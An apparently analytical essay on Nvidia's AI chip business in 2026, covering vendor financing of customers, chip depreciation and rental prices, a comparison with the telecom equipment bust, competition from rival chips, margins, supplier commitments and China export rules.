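Financing AI equipment is much harder when the customer lacks a strong credit rating. In August Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise over $500 billion of outside capital for AI computing. The plan had produced no loans by mid-November, according to *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Nvidia had offered to cover losses on the equipment's resale value up to about 25% of each deal, but lenders reportedly wanted more. Yet in October four of the six firms committed money to a $40 billion lease of computing equipment for SpaceX, which has an investment-grade rating.

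The contrast suggests that lenders doubt some of the customers more than they doubt the chips. It is also the best evidence that part of Nvidia's demand depends on Nvidia's help, because outside lenders declined to take that risk on the terms offered.

### How Nvidia's money returns as revenue

The simplest way for Nvidia to help pay for its own products is to buy shares in an AI developer. Suppose it pays $10 billion for new shares, and the developer spends it all on renting compute. If half of the rent ends up paying for Nvidia's products, Nvidia records $5 billion of sales. At its gross margin of about 75%, those products cost it $1.25 billion, so it has spent a net $6.25 billion in cash on $10 billion of shares. That is a low price if the developer succeeds. If the developer fails, the shares become worthless, but the $5 billion stays in Nvidia's past revenue.

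AI developers rarely buy the chips themselves. A cloud company borrows against the developer's contract and orders the equipment at the start, so the contract can support orders worth several times its yearly rent, as in Anthropic's lease of Google's chips.

**OpenAI.** In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in total, in stages as each gigawatt was installed, which tied its investment directly to its own sales. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares in a $110 billion funding round. Nvidia's $30 billion equals two-thirds of the cash OpenAI expects to use up this year.

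Nvidia also guarantees part of OpenAI's rent, on terms set out in its accounts for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026). SB Energy, a developer of power and data-centre sites, is building a campus in Ohio with about 4.25 gigawatts for computing equipment, and OpenAI will lease it in nine phases, each for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will pay up to $105 billion in total. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Kress reportedly cut the sum from $250 billion (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

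Nvidia will probably pay far less than the maximum. According to Cape Fear Advisors, each guarantee begins only when a finished building's lease does, from fiscal 2029. Nvidia then owes only what the landlord cannot recover by finding a new tenant or selling, and OpenAI has to pay Nvidia back. The arrangement ends if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. The rating agency S&P will add $4.2 billion to its measure of Nvidia's debt for the guarantees in fiscal 2029, rising to about $37.7 billion in fiscal 2032. None of Nvidia's present sales comes from the Ohio site, so the guarantee affects forecasts for 2028 and later.

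In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, much of it running on Nvidia's chips. The deal looked circular when Anthropic was small, but Anthropic now takes in far more than it spends on compute. It also rents Google's chips, so some of Nvidia's investment may have helped a competitor.

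Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and bought another $2 billion of them in January 2026. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia to pay until April 2032 for capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else. Nvidia has since made similar agreements with other AI cloud companies, which can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more. Nvidia owes less as other customers use the chips, and in some cases it receives a share of what they pay. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Kress defended the agreements by saying they were not loans and that Nvidia gets paid twice.

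Kress is right about good years, but in a slump many AI cloud companies would fail to sell their capacity at the same time, and Nvidia would start paying rent for idle chips just as its orders fell.

The table shows how much support was outstanding, mostly from Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of Nvidia's filings.

| Form of support | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that Nvidia has promised to buy | $25 billion | $20 billion, after buying $15.4 billion |
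| Promises to rent capacity from AI cloud companies | $36 billion | $32 billion |
| Guarantees of other companies' leases and similar costs, at most | $108.5 billion | $118 billion |
| Customers' unpaid bills | $63 billion | $81 billion |
| Nvidia's own future leases and cloud rentals | $74 billion | $102 billion |

Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). It has also tightened its terms, and now owes AI cloud companies nothing until they have arranged their financing and have the chips installed and working. In July, Nvidia expected to pass on $20 billion of the $74 billion in the last row to other companies, and most of the rest was for its own research and testing.

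### Ordinary vendor finance and overstated demand

Sellers of expensive equipment have long helped customers pay for it. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers have lent to airlines. This is harmless if the buyer will earn enough from the product to pay for it and the seller has judged the risk properly. A forecaster can then count the sale as real demand.

Vendor finance overstates demand when the buyer could neither pay from its own income nor borrow elsewhere on similar terms. In that case, the seller is giving a hidden discount. If Nvidia pays more for a customer's shares than they are worth, the excess is a price cut, and accounting rules require Nvidia to subtract it from revenue. Shares in a private AI developer are hard to value, so companies have plenty of room for judgement in applying those rules.

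Longer payment terms have a milder effect. Nvidia normally expects payment soon after delivery, but it gives some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year for large projects. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies, calculated that the average time to collect a bill rose from 45 days to 60 in the quarter to July. The October figures give about 64 days. A customer with a year to pay gets an interest-free loan, which saves it about 5% of the price at current interest rates. Customers with strong credit will almost certainly pay, but some may have ordered earlier than they otherwise would.

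Some of Nvidia's revenue could come from its own money. In the nine months to October, Nvidia bought about $58 billion of shares in other companies, equal to 20% of its $294 billion of revenue. For the same months of 2025, it put the figure for private companies at about 3% in a memo to analysts rejecting comparisons with past frauds.

The 20% is too high an estimate of the money that returns to Nvidia, because some of the companies are suppliers or financiers, and AI developers also pay for staff, buildings and other makers' chips. If half came back, it would account for 10% of revenue. Nvidia's promises to AI cloud companies might add 5%, if they support chip purchases of about the same value over two years. About 15% of current sales would then depend on Nvidia's own money or promises.

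This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. If OpenAI and Anthropic could have raised the same money elsewhere, the share might be 5%. If Nvidia's investment reassured other investors and lenders, the share might be 30%, close to Kress's figure of a quarter for AI developers and AI cloud companies combined. Either way, most of Nvidia's sales go to customers who can pay without its help.

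The cost to Nvidia is still noticeable. Its holdings in other companies rose from $40 billion in January to $99 billion in July, and it borrowed $25 billion in June. S&P kept its credit rating at AA in August, but Fortune reported that the price of insurance against an Nvidia default had risen.

### How long a chip earns money

A company that buys chips deducts their price from its profits gradually over their useful life, through an accounting charge called depreciation. For a $100 billion purchase, the charge is $16.7 billion a year over six years, or $33.3 billion a year over three. Suppose the chips bring in $30 billion a year after power, staff and other running costs. The company reports a yearly profit of $13.3 billion on the six-year schedule and a yearly loss of $3.3 billion on the three-year schedule, although it receives and pays the same cash in both cases.

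For a company that buys $100 billion of chips every year, the effect grows at first and then disappears. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and each purchase gets a full year's charge in its first year.

| Year | Charge over six years | Charge over three years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
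| 5 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The choice of depreciation schedule therefore matters most in the first years of a boom, when investors are deciding whether the spending will be profitable. The gap would also persist if purchases kept growing.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, made chip lifespans the centre of his case against AI shares in November 2025. He argued that chips last two or three years because Nvidia replaces its products so quickly, and estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He calculated that this would overstate Oracle's 2028 profit by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%. He also claimed that true final demand was tiny because suppliers were funding almost all the customers.

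The second claim was wrong, because the large cloud companies pay for so much from their own cash flow. The first is harder to dismiss, and if he is right about useful lives, his total is now too small. If companies buy $400 billion of chips and servers a year, the difference over the table's first three years is $400 billion.

The companies disagree about how long servers last. Microsoft and Alphabet raised their estimates from four years to six before AI chips dominated their purchases. In January 2025 Meta moved to five and a half years, which reduced its yearly depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The same month, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was moving faster. Nebius uses four years. There may be no single correct number, since a chip can train frontier models for two years and then spend several more handling ordinary requests.

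Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen chips last that long, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used and profitable. Nvidia's managers told analysts in November 2025 that every generation back to the A100's was fully in use, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Robbins of CoreWeave made the same point about the A100 and the even older V100. Burry answered that a chip can be heavily used without being valuable.

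By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs roughly 12 cents an hour in electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. An owner who has already paid for the chip will keep running it at almost any rent that covers electricity and a few other costs. Full use therefore shows that chips last physically, but whether the buyer gets its money back depends on the rent.

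### What chip rents show

Assume that an H100 costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, that customers rent it 80% of the time, and that power, space and staff cost $0.60 an hour. These are rough figures for an AI cloud company. The yearly income from one chip, before its purchase price, is:

(rent − $0.60) × 8,760 hours × 0.8

At $1.70 an hour, this comes to $7,700, and the chip takes 5.2 years to pay for itself. At $2.35 an hour, it comes to $12,300, and the chip takes 3.3 years. Interest would lengthen both periods.

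SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported that the price of one-year rental contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Amazon raised the price of some reserved AI capacity by about 15% in January 2026. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said rents were still rising in November.

This reversed an earlier fall in rents. Large cloud companies charged $8 an hour or more for an H100 in 2023, when the chips were new and scarce, but by 2025 many AI cloud companies charged little more than $2. If Burry were right that the chips last two or three years, rents for a chip from 2022 should have kept falling through 2026. CoreWeave had already said in late 2025 that when a contract for a large group of H100s ended, it rented them out again at about 95% of the original price.

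The evidence through 2026 therefore favours the companies, but it comes entirely from a shortage. Once Nvidia and its rivals can make enough chips, rents for old ones will depend on the price of doing the same work on the newest, and each new generation does more work per dollar. Old chips would then have to rent for much less, as they did in 2024 and early 2025, when supply briefly caught up. A six-year life is a reasonable accounting assumption only if rents do not fall that way again, and it is too early to know whether they will.

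Longer chip lives also reduce Nvidia's replacement sales. Customers who keep chips for six years replace a sixth of them each year, and those who keep them for three replace a third. On a world stock of 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, that is about 9 million replacements a year with six-year lives and 18 million with three-year lives. If Nvidia is right that its chips last, a larger share of its sales has to come from customers adding capacity, which they can stop doing at short notice. Limited power encourages earlier replacement, because a full data centre that swaps H100s for Blackwell chips gets about 1.7 times as much computing capacity from the same electricity.

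### Cisco and the telecom equipment makers

People who worry about Nvidia's deals often compare them with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Dozens of new phone and internet companies were building networks in the United States, mostly with money from bonds and bank loans. Internet traffic grew enormously, as they expected, but far more slowly than the capacity they built. Equipment makers competed for orders partly by lending money to their customers.

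By the end of 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nortel had promised $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion. Lucent had promised up to $2 billion to one borrower, the wireless network company Winstar. In 2001 Lucent refused to advance it more money, and Winstar went bankrupt that April.

Once bond investors stopped lending to the young phone companies, sales collapsed.

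| Company | Yearly revenue near the peak | Yearly revenue two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent | $28.9 billion (fiscal 2000) | $12.3 billion (fiscal 2002) |
| Nortel | $30.3 billion (2000) | $10.6 billion (2002) |
| Cisco | $22.3 billion (fiscal 2001) | $18.9 billion (fiscal 2003) |

Cisco's yearly figures don't show how suddenly its revenue fell in 2001. Revenue was $6.75 billion in the quarter to January, 55% more than a year earlier, then fell 30% to $4.73 billion in the next quarter. Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory that it had ordered for sales that didn't happen. Nvidia faces a similar risk from its commitments to its own suppliers.

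Cisco's shares peaked in March 2000 and had lost about half their value by the end of the year, while its sales were still setting records. In 2018, Nvidia's shares also fell before its sales did. Nvidia's position in December 2026 looks uncomfortably similar to Cisco's, though the fall in Nvidia's shares in 2022 was a false alarm.

Cisco financed a smaller share of its sales than Lucent, with commitments worth about 13% of a year's revenue, but its sales still dropped suddenly. Its customers owed most of their money to other lenders, who all withdrew at once. Nvidia's revenue could therefore fall by more than the 15% of sales that might depend on its own support. Its customers' total borrowing matters more than the share Nvidia supports.

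The comparison fails in other ways. Cisco was worth about 200 times its yearly profit at its peak, while Nvidia is worth about 13 times its annualized profit from the latest quarter, so a similar collapse in sales would hurt Nvidia's share price less. Nvidia's largest customers are among the most profitable companies in the world, but many of Cisco's and Lucent's had never made a profit. Phone companies left most of their new fibre unused, while AI cloud companies are still renting out chips from 2020. A glut of chips would also clear sooner than a glut of fibre, because fibre lasts for decades.

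Nvidia's own promises are nonetheless larger, relative to its sales, than Lucent's were. Its holdings in other companies in July, its agreements with AI cloud companies and its maximum guarantees total about $250 billion, or 69% of the last four quarters' revenue. Nearly half of that is the maximum Nvidia might have to pay, and those payments cannot start before fiscal 2029. Nvidia also bought its stakes in other companies mostly out of profit, while Lucent had much thinner profit margins with which to absorb losses.

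A halt in lending alone might cut Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue by 11%, from $107.6 billion to about $96 billion, whereas Nvidia forecasts 75% growth in total revenue over roughly the same period. This rough calculation assumes that in 2027 the large cloud companies spend only what their operations bring in, so that their purchases from Nvidia grow by 20%, and that everyone else's purchases halve. A fall as large as Lucent's or Nortel's would require the large cloud companies to cut their own spending deeply as well, which they would do only if they stopped believing that AI will be profitable.

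## Whether the spending stays with Nvidia

Nvidia could lose sales even if buyers keep spending. The large cloud companies design their own AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed up for more capacity from other makers than from Nvidia. Growing demand for compute therefore supports Nvidia's value only if Nvidia supplies that compute and keeps its margin.

### What keeps customers with Nvidia

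Most programmers use GPUs through a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each matrix multiplication to routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for its chips. Those routines, with the tools for writing and debugging new ones, make up CUDA. AMD has an equivalent called ROCm, and ordinary PyTorch code often runs on it with few changes. Custom routines are harder to move because an engineer has to rewrite and tune each one for the new chip.

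Suppose a rival's chip does the same work as Nvidia's for $0.50 an hour less, and moving the software to it takes 40 engineers one year and costs $20 million, at $500,000 each. A company that runs 10,000 chips around the clock would save $44 million a year and should switch, but one that runs 1,000 would save only $4.4 million a year and should stay with Nvidia.

CUDA therefore protects Nvidia's sales to small customers better than its sales to large ones. Large cloud companies bought 56% of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, but they rent many of those chips to smaller customers whose code runs on CUDA, so CUDA partly protects sales to the cloud companies too.

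Researchers still overwhelmingly use Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in AI papers, and projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of them this year. AMD's mentions nearly doubled, but only from 251 to 472, compared with 44,715 for Nvidia. The count doesn't reliably measure chip use at the largest developers, because they publish little of their best work. For example, mentions of Google's TPU fell 7% even though Google relies on it heavily. Nvidia also agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which has more than 18 million developers, according to 财联社's transcript of the November call.

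Networking is Nvidia's second protection. Its racks join 72 GPUs with its own high-speed NVLink links, so the GPUs can work on one model almost as if they were a single chip. A customer who replaces the GPUs has to replace those links too. By Epoch AI's breakdown, products other than computing hardware, mainly networking, brought in about $20 billion of Nvidia's $131 billion of data-centre revenue in the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

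A complete system also starts earning sooner. Kerravala reports that large cloud companies got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion. Repaying that over five years at 10% takes roughly $10 billion of income a year, so each month of delay costs the owner about $0.8 billion.

The third protection is supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in large quantities. They also need advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor on one base, and a substrate that connects the package to the circuit board. Nvidia has reserved a great deal of all three, so a rival with a better chip would still have to find suppliers. In November, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would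 expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full increase is due in the third quarter of 2028.

But a shortage also sends customers to rivals. Customers' August forecasts for fiscal 2028 exceed the sales Nvidia now expects by about $106 billion. That gap is several times AMD's yearly AI chip sales at the time, and some of the money will probably go to other makers. Once a company has paid to move its software, it has less reason to return to Nvidia.

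### Each maker's share of compute

Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60% in January 2026, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. It made a separate calculation for each maker.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by splitting the computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter among chip models, based on managers' comments, and dividing each model's share by an estimated price. Jensen Huang, for example, said that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, it estimates about 2.5 million up to October 2025, 15% below the 3 million that Huang's figures imply.

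Google publishes no TPU numbers, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles production of the chips. It estimates Google's part of that revenue and divides it by a chip price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on one company disclosure, known data centres and a few analysts. Epoch AI has most confidence in its Nvidia figures and least in those for Trainium. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* does not cover Microsoft or Meta as chip makers, so Nvidia's true share is a little lower than its figures show.

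A share of compute is different from a share of spending. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2024.

| Maker | H100-equivalents sold | Share of compute | Buyers' spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 832,000 | 61% | $23.1 billion | 80% |
| Google | 183,000 | 13% | $2.1 billion | 7% |
| AMD | 169,000 | 12% | $1.5 billion | 5% |
| Amazon | 132,000 | 10% | $0.5 billion | 2% |
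| Huawei | 45,000 | 3% | $1.8 billion | 6% |

The figure for Amazon's spending excludes its older chips, for which Epoch AI gives no price. Nvidia's customers paid about $27,700 per H100-equivalent, while Google paid about $11,500. The comparison uses peak speeds, which somewhat favors Google's chips. Even so, when work moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs, Nvidia loses far more revenue than Broadcom gains. Total spending on chips can therefore fall when customers switch, even if they get the same amount of compute.

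### Who buys the rival chips

Google uses its TPUs for its own products, including Gemini, its main AI model, and for cloud customers. Anthropic, the largest outside customer, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs and has since arranged the $34.5 billion lease of TPU systems. Anthropic is also the main outside user of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon built it a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity as part of a larger deal with Amazon.

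AMD, like Nvidia, sells GPUs to anyone. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and Meta made a similar promise in February 2026. In return, AMD gave each customer the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. The customer gains this right in stages, as it installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. AMD would not have needed to give away shares if it could have won these orders on price and quality alone.

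OpenAI is also developing its own chip with Broadcom. Air Street Press adds up the contracts that disclose their size in gigawatts.

| Developer | From Nvidia | From other makers | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 GW | 16 GW (6 AMD, 10 Broadcom) | 38% |
| Anthropic | 1 GW | 5 GW | 17% |

The shares are well below Nvidia's 60% of existing compute, and the true figure for Anthropic is probably lower still, because it has disclosed only part of its Trainium and TPU orders this way. But these shares are based on contracts, and most of the capacity doesn't exist yet. Kress also expects the leading developers to provide only about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue this year, so losing a third of that business would reduce data-centre sales by only about 5%.

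### Whether inference moves more easily than training

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange results constantly for weeks. Researchers also keep changing the code, so every experiment would need tuning for a new chip. In inference, the weights are fixed, and the model usually fits on a single rack or less. Engineers tune the code once for each model and then run it on millions of requests.

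DeepSeek's experience fits this pattern. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while using Ascend for inference. By December 2026 the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

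However, Google trains Gemini on TPUs and Anthropic trains on several makers' chips, so a developer with enough engineers can move training as well. Inference is becoming harder to move, because the largest mixture-of-experts models run across dozens of chips, which makes Nvidia's fast links more valuable. Developers also have to repeat the tuning for each new model, and they now release one every few months.

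On balance, inference is easier to move than training, mostly because a developer can try a rival's chip on one model and keep the rest on Nvidia's. Nvidia's share is therefore most exposed in the fastest-growing part of the market. Its safest customers are companies that use a few hundred or a few thousand chips for many different jobs.

### What a chip costs to make

Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the main early Blackwell GPU, costs about $6,400 to make, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. Huang said in 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's gross margin would be 79% to 84%, before it pays for research and other operating costs.

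Nvidia's overall gross margin is lower, at 74.8%, partly because it also sells racks full of parts that other companies make. Epoch AI's figure also predates much of the rise in memory prices.

A rival with an equally good chip and the same costs could charge $17,500, half of Nvidia's price at the middle of the range, and still keep a margin of 63%. Large buyers design their own chips because Nvidia's price is so far above the production cost. They pay a partner such as Broadcom the production cost plus a margin, and save most of what they would have paid Nvidia.

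### Why the margin is falling

In August Nvidia blamed rising memory prices for the fall in gross margin it forecasts for the current quarter, to between 71% and 72%, and called that quarter the low point. *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量* (钛媒体, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects the margin to recover to 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028 as its price rises take effect and newer, more profitable products sell in volume. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also links the new prices for fiscal 2028 to rising costs.

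Nvidia's margin can fall without its profit per chip falling. For example, a GPU that sells for $35,000 and costs Nvidia $8,750 has a margin of 75%. If memory adds $1,000 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by $1,000, it still earns $26,250 on each chip, but the margin drops to 72.9%. To keep the margin at 75%, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $4,000. Its forecast for fiscal 2028 looks much like what would happen if it raised prices only enough to cover its higher costs.

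So far, the fall in margin is better evidence of a memory shortage than of competition, because a company under serious pressure from rivals could not raise its prices. There would be stronger evidence of competition if memory became cheaper and Nvidia's margin did not recover. Kress told analysts in November that she was confident about pricing, but did not rule out adjusting prices if competition required it.

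### The $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew by $111 billion in three months, reaching $279 billion in August. The total came mainly from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*. Memory made up over half of it, based on the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

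The total has grown nearly eightfold in a year, from about $50 billion to $390 billion, while revenue doubled. Nvidia spent $29 billion on making its products in the third quarter, and at that pace the total would cover more than three years of production. At the $740 billion of revenue the company forecasts for fiscal 2028, the total would cover a little under two years.

Nvidia's managers see customers' plans before anyone else does, and they would not sign such supply contracts if they expected orders to stop, so the contracts are better evidence than the managers' speeches. Supply commitments rose before revenue did once before. They grew 63% in the quarter to October 2025, according to a call summary that the blog climateerinvest (2025) reposted, and Nvidia's revenue then doubled within a year.

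Nvidia can also commit to more supply than it can sell. In fiscal 2023, when demand for gaming chips slumped, it had to set aside about $2.2 billion for stock and supply contracts it no longer needed. In the spring of 2025, new US export rules stopped sales of the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that lowered its gross margin for the quarter by about ten points.

The present commitments could cause a much larger loss. Suppose $200 billion of them fall due in fiscal 2028 but revenue stays at this year's $423 billion. At a 72.5% margin, Nvidia would use about $116 billion of parts and have $84 billion left over. Writing off half of those parts would cost $42 billion and lower the gross margin by another ten points, on top of the profit lost on the missing sales.

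Memory would probably be cheaper by then, too, because the same slump would end the shortage. Nvidia might have to keep paying the prices it agreed to in 2026 while rivals with shorter contracts paid less, but it has not published the relevant terms. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which matches the sum of the $390 billion, its lease guarantees and its promises to rent capacity from AI cloud companies. A fall in demand would make all these commitments more expensive at once.

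### China

Nvidia excludes data-centre computing sales to China from its forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that chips made to comply with US rules for China accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while they were legal.

US rules are only part of the reason the sales stopped. In November 2025 Kress said that sizable orders "never materialized", because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. The H20 struggled because export rules had forced Nvidia to offer a chip that a local rival could match. According to Epoch AI, the H20 sold for about $12,000 and had 15% of an H100's peak speed, while Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $15,000 and had 35%. The gap was smaller in practice because the H20 had good memory for running models.

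Losing sales in China costs Nvidia little during a shortage, because it can sell the same parts to other customers. The loss will matter more when supply catches up with demand and Nvidia needs new customers.

Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

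The rule could reduce orders that Nvidia records as sales to other countries. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the chips in those orders end up serving Chinese customers. Because compute is scarce, the data centres should find other tenants for now, but their owners may order fewer chips next time. Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee export controls, and Congress is considering stricter ones in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

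Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. But each Chinese model that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips adds to the software available for them. If Washington allowed full sales again in 2028, Nvidia would face customers who had already done the work of switching.

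### If demand doubles and Nvidia's share and margin fall

Suppose the world buys 100 units of compute a year and Nvidia supplies 60. Its data-centre revenue is running at $430 billion a year, so each unit sells for about $7.2 billion and, at a 75% margin, costs $1.8 billion to make. The table doubles the world's purchases to 200 units, keeps the cost per unit the same and allows $40 billion a year for research and other running costs.

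| World buys | Nvidia's share | Gross margin | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units (today) | 60% | 75% | $430 billion | $283 billion |
| 200 units | 60% | 75% | $860 billion | $605 billion |
| 200 units | 40% | 75% | $573 billion | $390 billion |
| 200 units | 60% | 60% | $538 billion | $283 billion |
| 200 units | 40% | 60% | $358 billion | $175 billion |

In the last row, the world buys twice as much compute and Nvidia's profit falls by 38%. The lower margin reduces profit more than the smaller share does. Cutting the price from $7.2 billion to $4.5 billion a unit while costs stay the same lowers Nvidia's margin from 75% to 60% and halves its gross profit on each unit. That alone cancels the benefit of doubled demand.

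The example leaves out the yearly fall in the cost of a unit of compute, which would reduce Nvidia's profit. If that cost fell by 31%, in line with the usual 45% yearly gain in compute per dollar, and Nvidia still earned only 60%, the profit in the last row would be about $108 billion. At an unchanged earnings multiple, Nvidia's market value would fall by more than 60% while purchases of AI compute doubled.
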